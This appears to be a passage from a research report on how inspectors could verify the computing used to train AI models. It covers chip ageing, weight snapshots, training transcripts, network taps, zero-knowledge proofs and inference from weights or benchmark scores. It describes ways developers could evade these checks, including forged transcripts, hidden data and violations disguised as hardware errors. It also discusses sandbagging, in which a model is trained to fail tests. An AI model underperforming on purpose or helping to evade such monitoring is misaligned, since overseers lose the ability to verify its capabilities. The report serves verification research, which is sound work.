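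Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, studied naturally aged chips on 154 boards from a public testbed in France. Researchers had booked each board for a total of 2 to 18 months. The team recorded each board's start-up state 1,000 times and trained models on 107 of the boards. The best model estimated how long the other 47 had been used with an average error of 24 percent, or about three months for a board used for a year. It could also sort the boards into six-month bands fairly well, but that is too coarse to identify a 78-day run.

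The testbed boards had run many different programs, and no single program had left a clear pattern in their memory. Lanzieri and colleagues also examined microcontrollers that had run the same program for two years at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser in Germany. In those microcontrollers, the used and unused parts of the memory were easy to tell apart.

Transistors also switch more slowly as they wear, which offers another way to estimate use. Some signal paths through a chip age faster than others, so the gap between their delays grows. In *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs*, Vakil, Niknia and colleagues (2020) simulated five circuit designs at monthly intervals from 0 to 12 months of use and correctly classified all 65 cases as new or used. After adjusting for the expected delays, the gap was less than one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) in new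 circuits and between 12 and 36 picoseconds after a month. But a gap of about 39 picoseconds corresponded to twelve months of use in one design and three in another, so an inspector would need separate measurements for each type of chip. The method also requires the chip's layout and timing files, which the designer would have to provide.

Ageing can even preserve traces of data. Security researchers led by Colin Drewes showed this on FPGAs (chips that customers can rewire) rented from Amazon's cloud. By measuring small changes in signal delays, they recovered data that a previous user had loaded. They needed to know the physical layout of that user's design, and the data had to stay in the same place long enough to affect the delays. During training, the weights change at every step and the chip constantly moves data in and out of its caches, so a similar method seems unlikely to recover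 a model.

### Testing this on AI chips

None of these ageing studies tested an AI accelerator such as the H100. The H100's main cache alone holds about 50 megabytes, roughly 100,000 times as much SRAM as the microcontrollers in *Silicon Dating* have. With so many cells, random differences between them would largely average out. Williams and colleagues found some evidence of this in new chips. The average tendency of cells to start as 1 varied by 1.5 percentage points between chips with 512 bytes, but by only 0.05 points between chips of a different type with 64 kilobytes.

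The contents of the cache may make the test harder. When Williams and colleagues filled the memory with English text, which has a more even mix of 0s and 1s than most of their programs, accuracy fell to between 64 and 70 percent. The numbers in a training run change constantly, so many cache cells may hold 0 and 1 for similar amounts of time and show little change in their start-up state. Signal delays may be more useful in that case, because they don't depend on cells favouring one value.

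A convincing trial would start with unused accelerators of one type, preferably from several production batches. The testers would use some for training and some for answering users, and leave the rest idle, all for known periods, while recording their temperatures and voltages. They would also need NVIDIA's help to read the SRAM before the start-up software overwrites it, or to measure delays inside the chip. Someone who did not know the chips' histories would then have to estimate how each one had been used.

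Chip makers could make the test easier by adding a circuit that ages in a predictable way. Williams and colleagues cite designs that detect used chips with more than 99 percent accuracy within a month of moderate use, though in 2020 they knew of no product that included one. Even an accurate estimate of a chip's use would combine all the work it had done, so it could not separate a 78-day training run from a later year of answering users. The test would be more useful for checking a developer's claim that a warehouse full of chips had never been switched on.

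## Weight snapshots and training histories kept for inspectors

A chip's timers and error counts can show how long it has run, but not which model it was training. Under a scheme Shavit proposed in 2023, chips would occasionally record fingerprints of the weights, and the developer would explain them with a history of the run, called a training transcript. Newer proposals put the recording equipment on the network cables, or use mathematical proofs so that the inspector never handles the developer's secrets. Such evidence could be far more precise than an electricity bill, because it would identify the model and the number of training steps. But it would exist only if the developer accepted the system before the run began.

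### What the chip records

During the training of a large model, each chip holds only part of the weights, called a shard. The chips update their shards after every step, so a shard reflects all the training so far. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly interrupts the work, copies the shard to the developer's own storage, and computes a hash of it to serve as the fingerprint. The firmware either keeps the hash in permanent memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The interruptions come at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in other weights just beforehand.

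The inspector can't learn anything about the model from the hash, but if they later ask for the shard, the developer has to produce exactly the numbers that give this hash. The shard is of little use alone, since the inspector can't tell how many others there were. It is valuable because it results from specific starting weights, settings and batches of data in a specific order, and the developer must supply a transcript that leads to it. From the transcript, the inspector can get the number of weights (N) and tokens (D), calculate the size of the run as 6 × N × D, and check whether the data followed any rules that apply to it.

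The developer needs a transcript for every run that left a fingerprint on an inspected chip, including small experiments, because a weight shard from a week-long test looks much like one from a frontier run.

The inspector chooses which chips to inspect by drawing serial numbers at random from a register of all the developer's chips. The inspector then visits the data centre, or the developer sends the servers to a neutral site. In either place, the inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Shavit accepts that a government with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its security features, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that is very hard to hide.

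The firmware would also need to locate the weights in memory, and their location differs from program to program. Shavit suggests recording the program along with the weights so that the inspector can work out the location later. NVIDIA has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips, but nobody has implemented Shavit's full scheme.

### How many chips an inspector has to check

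An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip, because a single fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Shavit calculates the number of inspections as

s ≥ (Tₘ ÷ T) × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q),

where q = H ÷ (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)). The symbols mean the following:

- s is the number of chips to inspect in each inspection period.
- Tₘ is the length of that period in days, and also the longest acceptable delay between the end of a run and its detection.
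- T is the length of the run in days.
- p is the desired probability of detection.
- H is the size of the run in FLOP.
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day.

The chance that one inspection finds evidence is q. The first part of q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run, assuming the developer used as few chips as possible. The second part is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot during the period. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip takes three in 30 days on average, and 95 percent of chips take at least one. The chance that s inspections all find nothing is (1 − q)ˢ. The factor Tₘ ÷ T is included because a longer run has to go undetected through several rounds of inspections.

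One row of Shavit's table is for Chinchilla-280B, a hypothetical model with 280 billion weights. The right-hand column is for Llama 3.1 405B, under the same assumptions of H100 chips at peak speed, 0.1 snapshots a day, a 30-day period and 90 percent detection.

| | Chinchilla-280B (Shavit) | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run in FLOP | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| H100-days at peak speed | 115,000 | 440,000 |
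| H100s needed to finish in a year | 314 | about 1,200 |
| Inspections a year if the developer owns 1,000 chips | 7 | too few chips to finish in a year |
| Inspections a year if it owns 100,000 | 771 | about 200 |
| Inspections a year if it owns 10 million | 77,200 | about 20,100 |

Suppose the developer of the Llama-sized run owns 100,000 chips and spreads the work over a year. It needs about 1,200 chips, or 1.2 percent of its stock. Allowing for chips without a snapshot, each inspection has a 1.14 percent chance of finding evidence, and 200 inspections together have a 90 percent chance. If the developer finishes in 30 days instead, it needs nearly 15,000 chips, which are easier to find, but the inspector has only one round to find them. By the formula, a 90 percent chance then requires 187 inspections a year, almost as many. Shavit shows more generally that using fewer chips for longer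 reduces the probability of detection by less than 5 percent, while using more chips for a shorter time increases it.

The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the stock of chips, because the same run occupies a smaller share of a larger stock. Larger runs take fewer inspections to catch. With 10 million chips, catching a run as large as Grok 4's would take about 1,500 inspections a year, compared with 20,100 for the Llama-sized run.

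The stock of chips is especially important for a treaty, because a government could make several companies contribute chips to one run. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one developer's. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

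The formula is conservative in one respect, since real developers use more chips than the minimum. Meta used 16,384 chips for about 78 days, long enough for nearly every chip to have taken a snapshot. If those chips had belonged to a stock of 100,000, an inspector who checked 13 chips at random after the run would have had a 90 percent chance of finding a fingerprint from it.

But a fingerprint proves a violation only if the chip took it after the run passed the legal limit, because the developer could have stopped lawfully at any earlier point. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit, in which the second half of the training produces incriminating snapshots. For an inspector to have a 90 percent chance of proving that a run the size of Llama's was illegal, the limit would have to be 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the inspector would have to check about 400 chips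 a year instead of 200.

### What the guarantee assumes

The inspector has to know about every chip. A developer with 20,000 unregistered H100s could repeat the Llama run in about 64 days, and random checks of its registered chips would never find it. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory to their final owner, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme requires. Shavit hopes these will matter less as newer chips overtake them.

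The firmware also has to take the snapshots as promised. The chip maker would sign only firmware that does so, and the chip would run only signed firmware. The chip would also have to refuse older versions, in case the maker had once signed firmware without this function. An inspector from a rival country might still suspect the chip maker of secretly giving the developer a way to turn the snapshots off. Shavit recommends published designs for the security components but does not solve the wider problem of supply-chain sabotage.

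The guarantee covers only the chips on which the developer allows monitoring. Scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot reliably tell that work from training. Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers find a way to do this, and would also like to spare universities and small laboratories the cost of compliance. An inspector could then rule out a forbidden run only on the monitored chips.

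### Testing a transcript without repeating the run

The simplest way to check a transcript is to train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for every run in the world would cost as much as all the developers together had spent on training. Developers would also have to hand over their data and weights. Even then, the results would normally differ slightly, because small rounding differences between two runs accumulate.

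Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets an inspector check a training run by repeating only a small part of it. They originally designed it to help a company prove that it had trained a model it claimed to own. The developer keeps checkpoints at regular intervals. The inspector confirms that the starting weights look random, then picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, the inspector trains the earlier checkpoint on the data the transcript lists for that segment and checks whether the result is close to the later checkpoint.

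Saving a full checkpoint every 1,000 steps would have divided the Llama run's 1.2 million steps into 1,200 segments. The checkpoints would have taken up about 5.8 petabytes, a small part of the 240 petabytes in Meta's storage system. If a tenth of the segments were false, an inspector who re-ran 22 segments chosen at random would have a 90 percent chance of including at least one false segment. The re-run would use less than 2 percent of the original computation, but it would still take 1,000 H100s more than three weeks.

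An inspector who re-runs a segment of training must also decide how closely the resulting weights have to match the reported ones. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) divides the distance between the two sets of weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment. A result of 0.01 means the discrepancy is 1 percent of the movement. The inspector has to set the limit high enough to tolerate ordinary rounding differences, which also leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat.

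Choi and colleagues add a test that takes much less computation, so the inspector can apply it to every segment. It works because a model temporarily memorizes the text it has just been trained on. The inspector samples text from one segment, measures the model's prediction error on it at several checkpoints, and compares those errors with the errors on text the developer never used for training. If the transcript is accurate, the model's advantage on the training text is largest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, and then fades. If the developer invented the checkpoint or listed the wrong text, the peak should be missing or in the wrong place.

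The researchers found this pattern in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and in two models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 1 billion weights. It was clearer in the larger Pythia model. It also appeared when GPT-2 went through the same text twice in different orders. For Pythia, they needed only a tenth of the training text and a few checkpoints around each segment. (The order of the data can also help to show which earlier model a developer built on.)

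The same test can reveal that a developer skipped some of the text it listed. The inspector finds the level of improvement that 90 percent of the unused passages reach, then counts how many of the listed passages fall short of it. About 10 percent should fall short if the developer skipped all the listed text, and very few if it trained on all of it. A result of 2 percent would mean that the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the listed text. Since a limit on FLOP is partly a limit on the amount of data, a developer would usually want to hide extra text instead. To detect that, the inspector has to rely more on re-running segments.

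Choi and colleagues also require the developer to commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which the software generates the starting weights and the order of the data. This gives the developer much less freedom to choose a convenient history afterwards. Together, their tests can require as little as 1.3 percent of the original computation. Other researchers had forged proofs under the early schemes, and Choi and colleagues report that their tests catch every forgery published up to then.

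Nobody has proved that the tests would also catch new forgeries. Shavit points out that an inspector needs stronger protection than a model's owner, because a government might be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on the run. The inspector has an advantage, because the developer has to submit the transcript without knowing which tests it will face. Inspectors could keep some of the tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods.

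The tests are also harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The developer can't commit to the data beforehand because the model produces it during training. This kind of training has become more important for advanced models, so a transcript that covers only the first phase of training may leave out much of what made a model capable.

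### Making a repeated run match exactly

Rounding differences arise because a chip can store only a limited number of digits. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a different order can change the last digit of the result. Different types of chip divide the work differently, so they add numbers in different orders. Over thousands of steps the differences grow, and two honestly reported runs of the same training end with different weights.

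*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to remove the differences between chips' results altogether. The developer's chips calculate with more digits than they need and round the result after each operation. This is usually enough, but sometimes two chips get results just on either side of the point where rounding changes direction, so they round differently. The developer therefore records which way its chips rounded when a result was close to that point, and the auditor's chips round the same way.

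The method produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip. The team tested it on an image classifier with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, trained further on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The GPT-2 records took up about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step.

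If checkpoints can be matched exactly, the two sides can settle a dispute quickly. Both keep hashes of their checkpoints and compare one from the middle of the run. If the two hashes match, the first discrepancy is in the second half of the run; otherwise it is in the first. They could repeat this to find the first disputed step among 1.2 million in about 20 comparisons. A judge would then need to rerun only a small part of the training to see who was right.

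This is a working system with published code, but it would be hard to use for a frontier model. The auditor repeats the entire run, which is reasonable when a small company checks a supplier's work but not when an inspector checks a run that took 16,384 chips. The records would also take up too much storage. Each GPT-2 step covered 512 tokens, so the records came to at least 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens would have produced about 550 petabytes, and a model larger than GPT-2 would need more per token. The chips used only a tiny fraction of the recorded rounding decisions, so a better way to predict which ones matter could save a lot of space.

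Inspectors could avoid much of this trouble by using the same type of chip as the developer and fixing the order of its calculations. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang tested this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, on eight H100s training a model with 7 billion weights. Fixing the order slowed training by 1.6 percent with passages of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 percent with passages of 8,192, the length Meta used for most of the Llama run. Larger models need an additional kind of exchange between the chips in a server, and the settings that made this exchange repeatable cut its speed by at least 64 percent. The team thinks specially written software could avoid this slowdown, but has not built it.

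### Recording the traffic of a data centre

All these tests give the inspector access to trade secrets. Shavit proposes that both sides run the tests on a neutral computing cluster that is cut off from outside networks and releases only the verdict. But both sides would have to trust the cluster's chips as well as the firmware on the developer's chips. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture without adding any circuitry, and that this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. China and the United States would each have little reason to trust a chip designed by a company from the other country.

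*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the traffic at the edge of the data centre instead. Every cable to the outside world would pass through a monitoring device called a network tap. To remove places where the developer could hide messages, the tap would overwrite the parts of each data packet that software can normally fill freely, using random numbers that both sides helped to generate, and send the packets on a fixed schedule. A processor that the inspector trusts would then hash the contents and send only the hashes to the inspector.

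The developer needs assurance that only the hashes reach the inspector. The hashes therefore travel through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light between two fibres, and the developer receives an identical copy. The developer can calculate the hashes from its own record of the traffic and check that they match the copy. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it, and neither has to trust the other's processors.

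The inspector can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The developer has to keep that data for as long as the agreement requires, and fails the check if the data is missing. The developer therefore can't use the excuse that someone threw the data away, which makes ordinary logs unreliable as evidence. Both sides also record when each hash arrives, so the developer can't change the date of a transfer afterwards.

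The most revealing transfer from a training run would be the export of the finished weights. Llama's 810 gigabytes would take about 65 seconds to leave through a single 100-gigabit link, and the developer would have to explain that minute of traffic. But a model can also answer users from the building where the developer trained it, in which case the tap would record the incoming training text and the outgoing answers but never the weights. Cankaya and colleagues designed the tap mainly for the traffic between users and models. It is meant to stop the developer from secretly getting results out of the data centre, and it doesn't directly prevent secret work inside.

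Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a larger system built around such taps. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In this system, the inspector chooses hashes at random, and the developer feeds the corresponding data into a sealed room inside its data centre. The room holds at least three small clusters, one that the developer trusts, one that the inspector trusts, and one from a third party. Each cluster repeats the declared computation and checks whether it was allowed. A result leaves the room only if all three agree, and it can be as short as the hashes of the suspicious data.

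Random sampling reduces the number of records an inspector has to check here too. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the records are false, whether the data centre has a thousand chips or a million. Sampling is less useful against rare violations. If only one record in 1,000 were false, 300 checks would have a 26 percent chance of finding a false record.

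Cankaya thinks a total FLOP count reveals too little about whether developers comply with rules on what they build and how they use it. The proposed system would identify each pass of data through a model. To monitor training in this detail, the inspector would have to surround the whole cluster with taps, or tap the much faster links over which chips exchange results. The engineering company Amodo Design, which also ran the memory-wiping tests, is studying whether simple optical splitters can work on links that fast.

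Many of the components already exist, but nobody has built the complete tap. Deutsche Börse uses 60 commercial devices in Frankfurt to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its exchange, and researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from fast network traffic. Arms-control laboratories have built computers that analyse secret measurements of a nuclear warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed. Cankaya and colleagues tested their tap design only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of one real link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The sealed room is also still a proposal, although Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces the answers of a model with 4 billion weights without using the original type of chip.

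Even a system that worked as designed would need a procedure for handling mismatches, because a faulty chip or a software error could cause one even if the developer hadn't cheated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama's would contain between 100 and 1,000 undetected hardware errors. They add that a careful cheat might disguise a violation as one of these errors. Inspectors could destroy the agreement with false alarms if they treated every mismatch as a violation, but the developer would have little to fear from being caught if they accepted every excuse.

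### Proving a run without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without showing the numbers in it. A developer could use one to prove that it had followed a declared training procedure while keeping the weights, the data and the model's design secret. The inspector could check the proof on an ordinary computer. Cankaya therefore treats such proofs as a possible replacement for a sealed room if they become practical.

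Proofs of training are extremely slow at present. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model with 10 million weights. At that pace, proving 1.2 million steps would take 50 years. Other researchers have proved single steps of a limited kind of fine-tuning for a model with 13 billion weights. These systems first convert the model's decimal numbers to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

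Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce the overhead to between 2 and 10 percent for a run like Llama's, because their design proves only small random samples. The developer first publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. In a trial step at the beginning, it proves that its chips follow the declared procedure on data the inspector has chosen. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers. The inspector can then choose any step and ask for a proof that part of the calculation is consistent with all these hashes.

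For each large table of results, the inspector checks 4,605 random entries. If at least 1 percent of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be at most about 1 in 10²⁰. The proof also includes a running total of FLOP, which must stay below the limit the developer declared at the start.

A developer exceeding this limit would have to hide extra weights, data or steps. Extra weights would not match the hash of the declared model. If the developer had secretly doubled the data, seven random checks would have a 99 percent chance of finding text missing from the declared dataset. Extra steps would produce extra rounds of traffic between servers, which the taps would count. These checks take much less work than a general test of the whole procedure, so a limit on the size of a run may be one of the easier rules to enforce this way.

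The cost estimate assumes a $100 million training budget. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would cost $1.6 million to $8.2 million, a range extrapolated from the measurements on the much smaller model. Hashing would add an estimated $0.5 million to $1.5 million. Proving one small operation would take about 20 seconds on 1,024 chips and cost $12, while proving a complete training step would take seven hours and cost $14,000. About 10,600 proofs, nearly all of small operations, would cost $326,000. These proving costs are based on assumed speeds that the team has not yet measured.

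Storage limits how far back an inspector can look, because the developer needs the weights from a step to answer questions about it. The design keeps weights for the latest 100 steps, which would take up 81 terabytes for Llama but cover less than ten minutes of training. To answer questions about the rest of the run, the developer would have to keep every version of the weights, or save regular checkpoints and enough information to repeat the steps in between exactly. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for all 126 layers and 1.2 million steps would fit in about 30 gigabytes, so the inspector could keep them indefinitely, but they would be of little use once the developer had deleted its checkpoints.

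The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centres, all of which developers now use. The taps also miss traffic between chips inside the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems, including how to match the bytes on a network cable to the numbers in the model.

The proof itself is the riskiest of these. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation, which determines how each weight should change, for a complete language model using the same arithmetic as the chips. The team's first target is a model with only a million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the system. If the work goes well, they expect to have a proof of concept that developers could deploy around the middle of 2029, after about 36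 months of work. They estimate that specially designed chips would take six to ten years.

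## How much computing a model's weights reveal

Logs, snapshots and transcripts exist only if somebody made and kept them. A successful run always leaves weights, which an inspector might obtain from a leak, a seizure or a public download. The run takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, so an inspector who has only the weights needs to find both numbers.

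The inspector can easily find N by counting the numbers in the model file. For a mixture-of-experts model, the inspector also has to know how many experts are active for each token, which is a setting in the software. The inspector could try several settings and keep the one at which the model predicts text best.

The weights don't record D, the number of training tokens, which varies widely between models of the same size. *ÜberWeb* lists three models with 8 billion weights each, trained on 1, 15 and 36 trillion tokens. Training them took between 4.8 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a 36-fold range. The inspector has to infer D from the effects of training, such as how well the model predicts text, how it scores on tests, or what its weights look like.

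### Working back from the prediction error

Models predict text better when they have trained on more of it, and the improvement follows a fairly regular curve called a scaling law. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one, usually named after their model Chinchilla:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ.

The loss is the model's average error per token on text it has not seen. (For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer.) E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a limited number of weights, and the third is the penalty for limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Solving for D gives

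D = (B ÷ (loss − E − A ÷ Nᵃ))^(1 ÷ b).

For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.083, or 1.819. An inspector who measured exactly that loss would recover the right token count. A measurement 0.01 too high, an error of about half a percent, would lower the inferred count by 33 percent to 10.4 trillion, and one 0.01 too low would raise it by 58 percent to 24.7 trillion. The estimate of training compute could therefore fall anywhere between 2.5 and 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a small error matters so much because, at this scale, even doubling the training data would lower the predicted loss by only 0.015.

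That calculation assumes the constants are correct, but they are a larger source of error than the measurement. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reanalysed 240 of DeepMind's training runs and found that E and b differed significantly from the published values. The new fit raises E to 1.82 and b to 0.37, and predicts a loss of 1.893 for Llama. An inspector who measured 1.893 but used the original constants would infer 1.6 trillion tokens, a tenth of the true number. With the new constants, a measured loss of 1.819 would give no answer, because even unlimited data could not bring the predicted loss for a model of this size below 1.86.

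Errors of this size could hide a false declaration. Suppose Meta had claimed to train on only 2 trillion tokens. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.884 for such a model, 0.065 higher than for the real one. But the two sets of constants, fitted to the same experiments, give predictions for the real model that differ by 0.074, so the inspector could not be confident that the claim was false.

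*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how different constants can fit the same runs about equally well. The usual procedure searches from 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best fit, but one that is nearly as good may predict quite different results for larger models. DeepMind's experiments went up to about 16 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has 25 times as many.

The constants also depend on the text and on how the software cuts it into tokens. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits them separately for each dataset. According to Meta, an average token of English text covers 3.94 characters in Llama 3 and 3.17 in Llama 2. A loss of 1.82 per Llama 3 token would therefore equal 1.46 per Llama 2 token. The inspector can correct for this difference by calculating the loss per character. Correcting for unknown training data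 is much harder, since a model trained mostly on computer code will predict code well and novels badly.

Someone with the developer's data and settings could train a series of small models and fit new constants to them. But a developer willing to share the data and settings could also share a training transcript, which gives D directly.

### Working back from test scores

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could infer the computation used in pre-training from a model's scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, because more computation lowers the loss and a lower loss usually means higher scores. This method requires no trade secrets. They suggest using it for spot checks on models that seem clearly below the legal threshold.

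Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide the ingredients for such an estimate. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and related it to the size of the training run:

score = k × ln(FLOP) + q,

where k is the benefit of extra computation and q the quality of the developer's methods and data. In three generations of Llama models, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, with an average of 0.168. At the average, an error of 0.1 in the score changes the inferred FLOP by a factor of 1.8.

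The unknown q causes much larger errors. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. If q were the same for both, GPT-5 would have needed 28 times as much computation as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, it actually used less, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. An inspector relying on scores would have ranked the two runs in the wrong order.

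An inspector must allow for improvements in training methods, which reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Researchers disagree widely about how fast this happens. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year if the data and model size stay the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models in which the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Ho and colleagues estimate 6, but their results range from 1 to 50 depending on which Llama models they use in the calculation. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually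 be 60× per Year* has the highest central estimate of these.

Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical model that is equally capable but was trained two years later.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Size of the later run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6 times | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7 times | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
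| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| MIRI | 60 times | 1.1 × 10²² |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 1,400, partly because the studies measure different things. The lowest estimate excludes gains from better data, whereas MIRI's tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least computing, whatever the source of the savings. An inspector would want to include better data, so the lowest estimate is probably too low for this purpose. But even the range that Epoch AI considers likely, from 2 to 50 times a year, produces a 625-fold uncertainty after two years.

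A more precise yearly average wouldn't fully solve this, because developers working at the same time differ in skill. The gain from better methods also depends on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that a decade of better methods may have cut the computing needed by a factor of only 20 in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, but by a factor of more than 3,000 in the largest runs.

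A developer can also make a model look weaker than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. Erben and colleagues raise this as an objection to legal thresholds based on benchmarks, and it applies equally to their proposal for inferring computation. The developer could train the model to fail certain tests, or submit a different version from the one it uses. An inspector who has the weights can choose the model's instructions and train it a little further to bring back a hidden skill, but can't be sure that the model has recovered all of its ability. Conversely, a developer that trained heavily on test-like questions could appear to have used more computation than it did.

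Scores are therefore more useful for choosing which developers to investigate than for proving a violation. If a developer declares 10²³ FLOP and its model scores as well as models from the same year that took 10²⁵, a regulator has good reason to ask for the logs, though the developer may have an innocent explanation.

### Looking for a token count in the weights

Loss and test scores are indirect evidence. Researchers have also tried to learn about training from the weights themselves, mostly with small networks. They train thousands of networks with known settings, then train a second program to predict those settings, or the networks' accuracy, from the weights. *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (2025) describes predicting a network's performance from just the average and spread of the weights in each layer. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest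 Training* (2026) cites a study that used the weights to monitor how far training had progressed.

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, came closest to what an inspector needs. They adapted Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to small sets of images more than 2,000 times, using a method called LoRA that stores the changes in separate small matrices. Smaller sets produced larger changes because the model overfitted to them more quickly. From the changes alone, their program could tell with 92 percent accuracy whether a model had trained on 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images. When the possible sizes ranged from one to six images, it picked the exact number 69 percent of the time.

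These programs learn from many examples of the same kind of model trained in much the same way. Nobody can train thousands of frontier models to provide examples, and the few frontier models with published token counts differ in design, data and training settings.

The size of a model's weights is a poor measure of how much training it has had, because it doesn't change steadily as training continues. Training makes the weights grow at first, but developers usually apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and eventually the two effects balance. In the models examined by *Diffract* (2026), the overall size of the weights peaked after about 100 billion tokens. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents the training of a model with a billion weights, some of the attention weights stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens. Developers now train models of that size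 on trillions of tokens.

*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) compared 12 released models trained on 300 billion to 36 trillion tokens. In the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights in a typical language model, the distribution of weight sizes had almost the same shape in every model. A number describing that shape stayed between 1.186 and 1.204, and random weights before training give about 1.20. The typical size of the weights varied, but not because of the amount of text. Five models in the Pythia family were all trained on 300 billion tokens, yet the weights of one were 50 percent larger than those of another. The differences roughly followed the weight decay and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

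Attention layers may contain more information. *Diffract* shows that the pattern of strong and weak directions in these layers keeps changing as a model with a billion weights trains on 20 to 400 billion tokens. But Ding found that attention layers in the Pythia models generally changed more at higher learning rates, even though every model had trained for the same number of steps. An inspector wouldn't know the learning rate, and neither study estimated an unknown token count.

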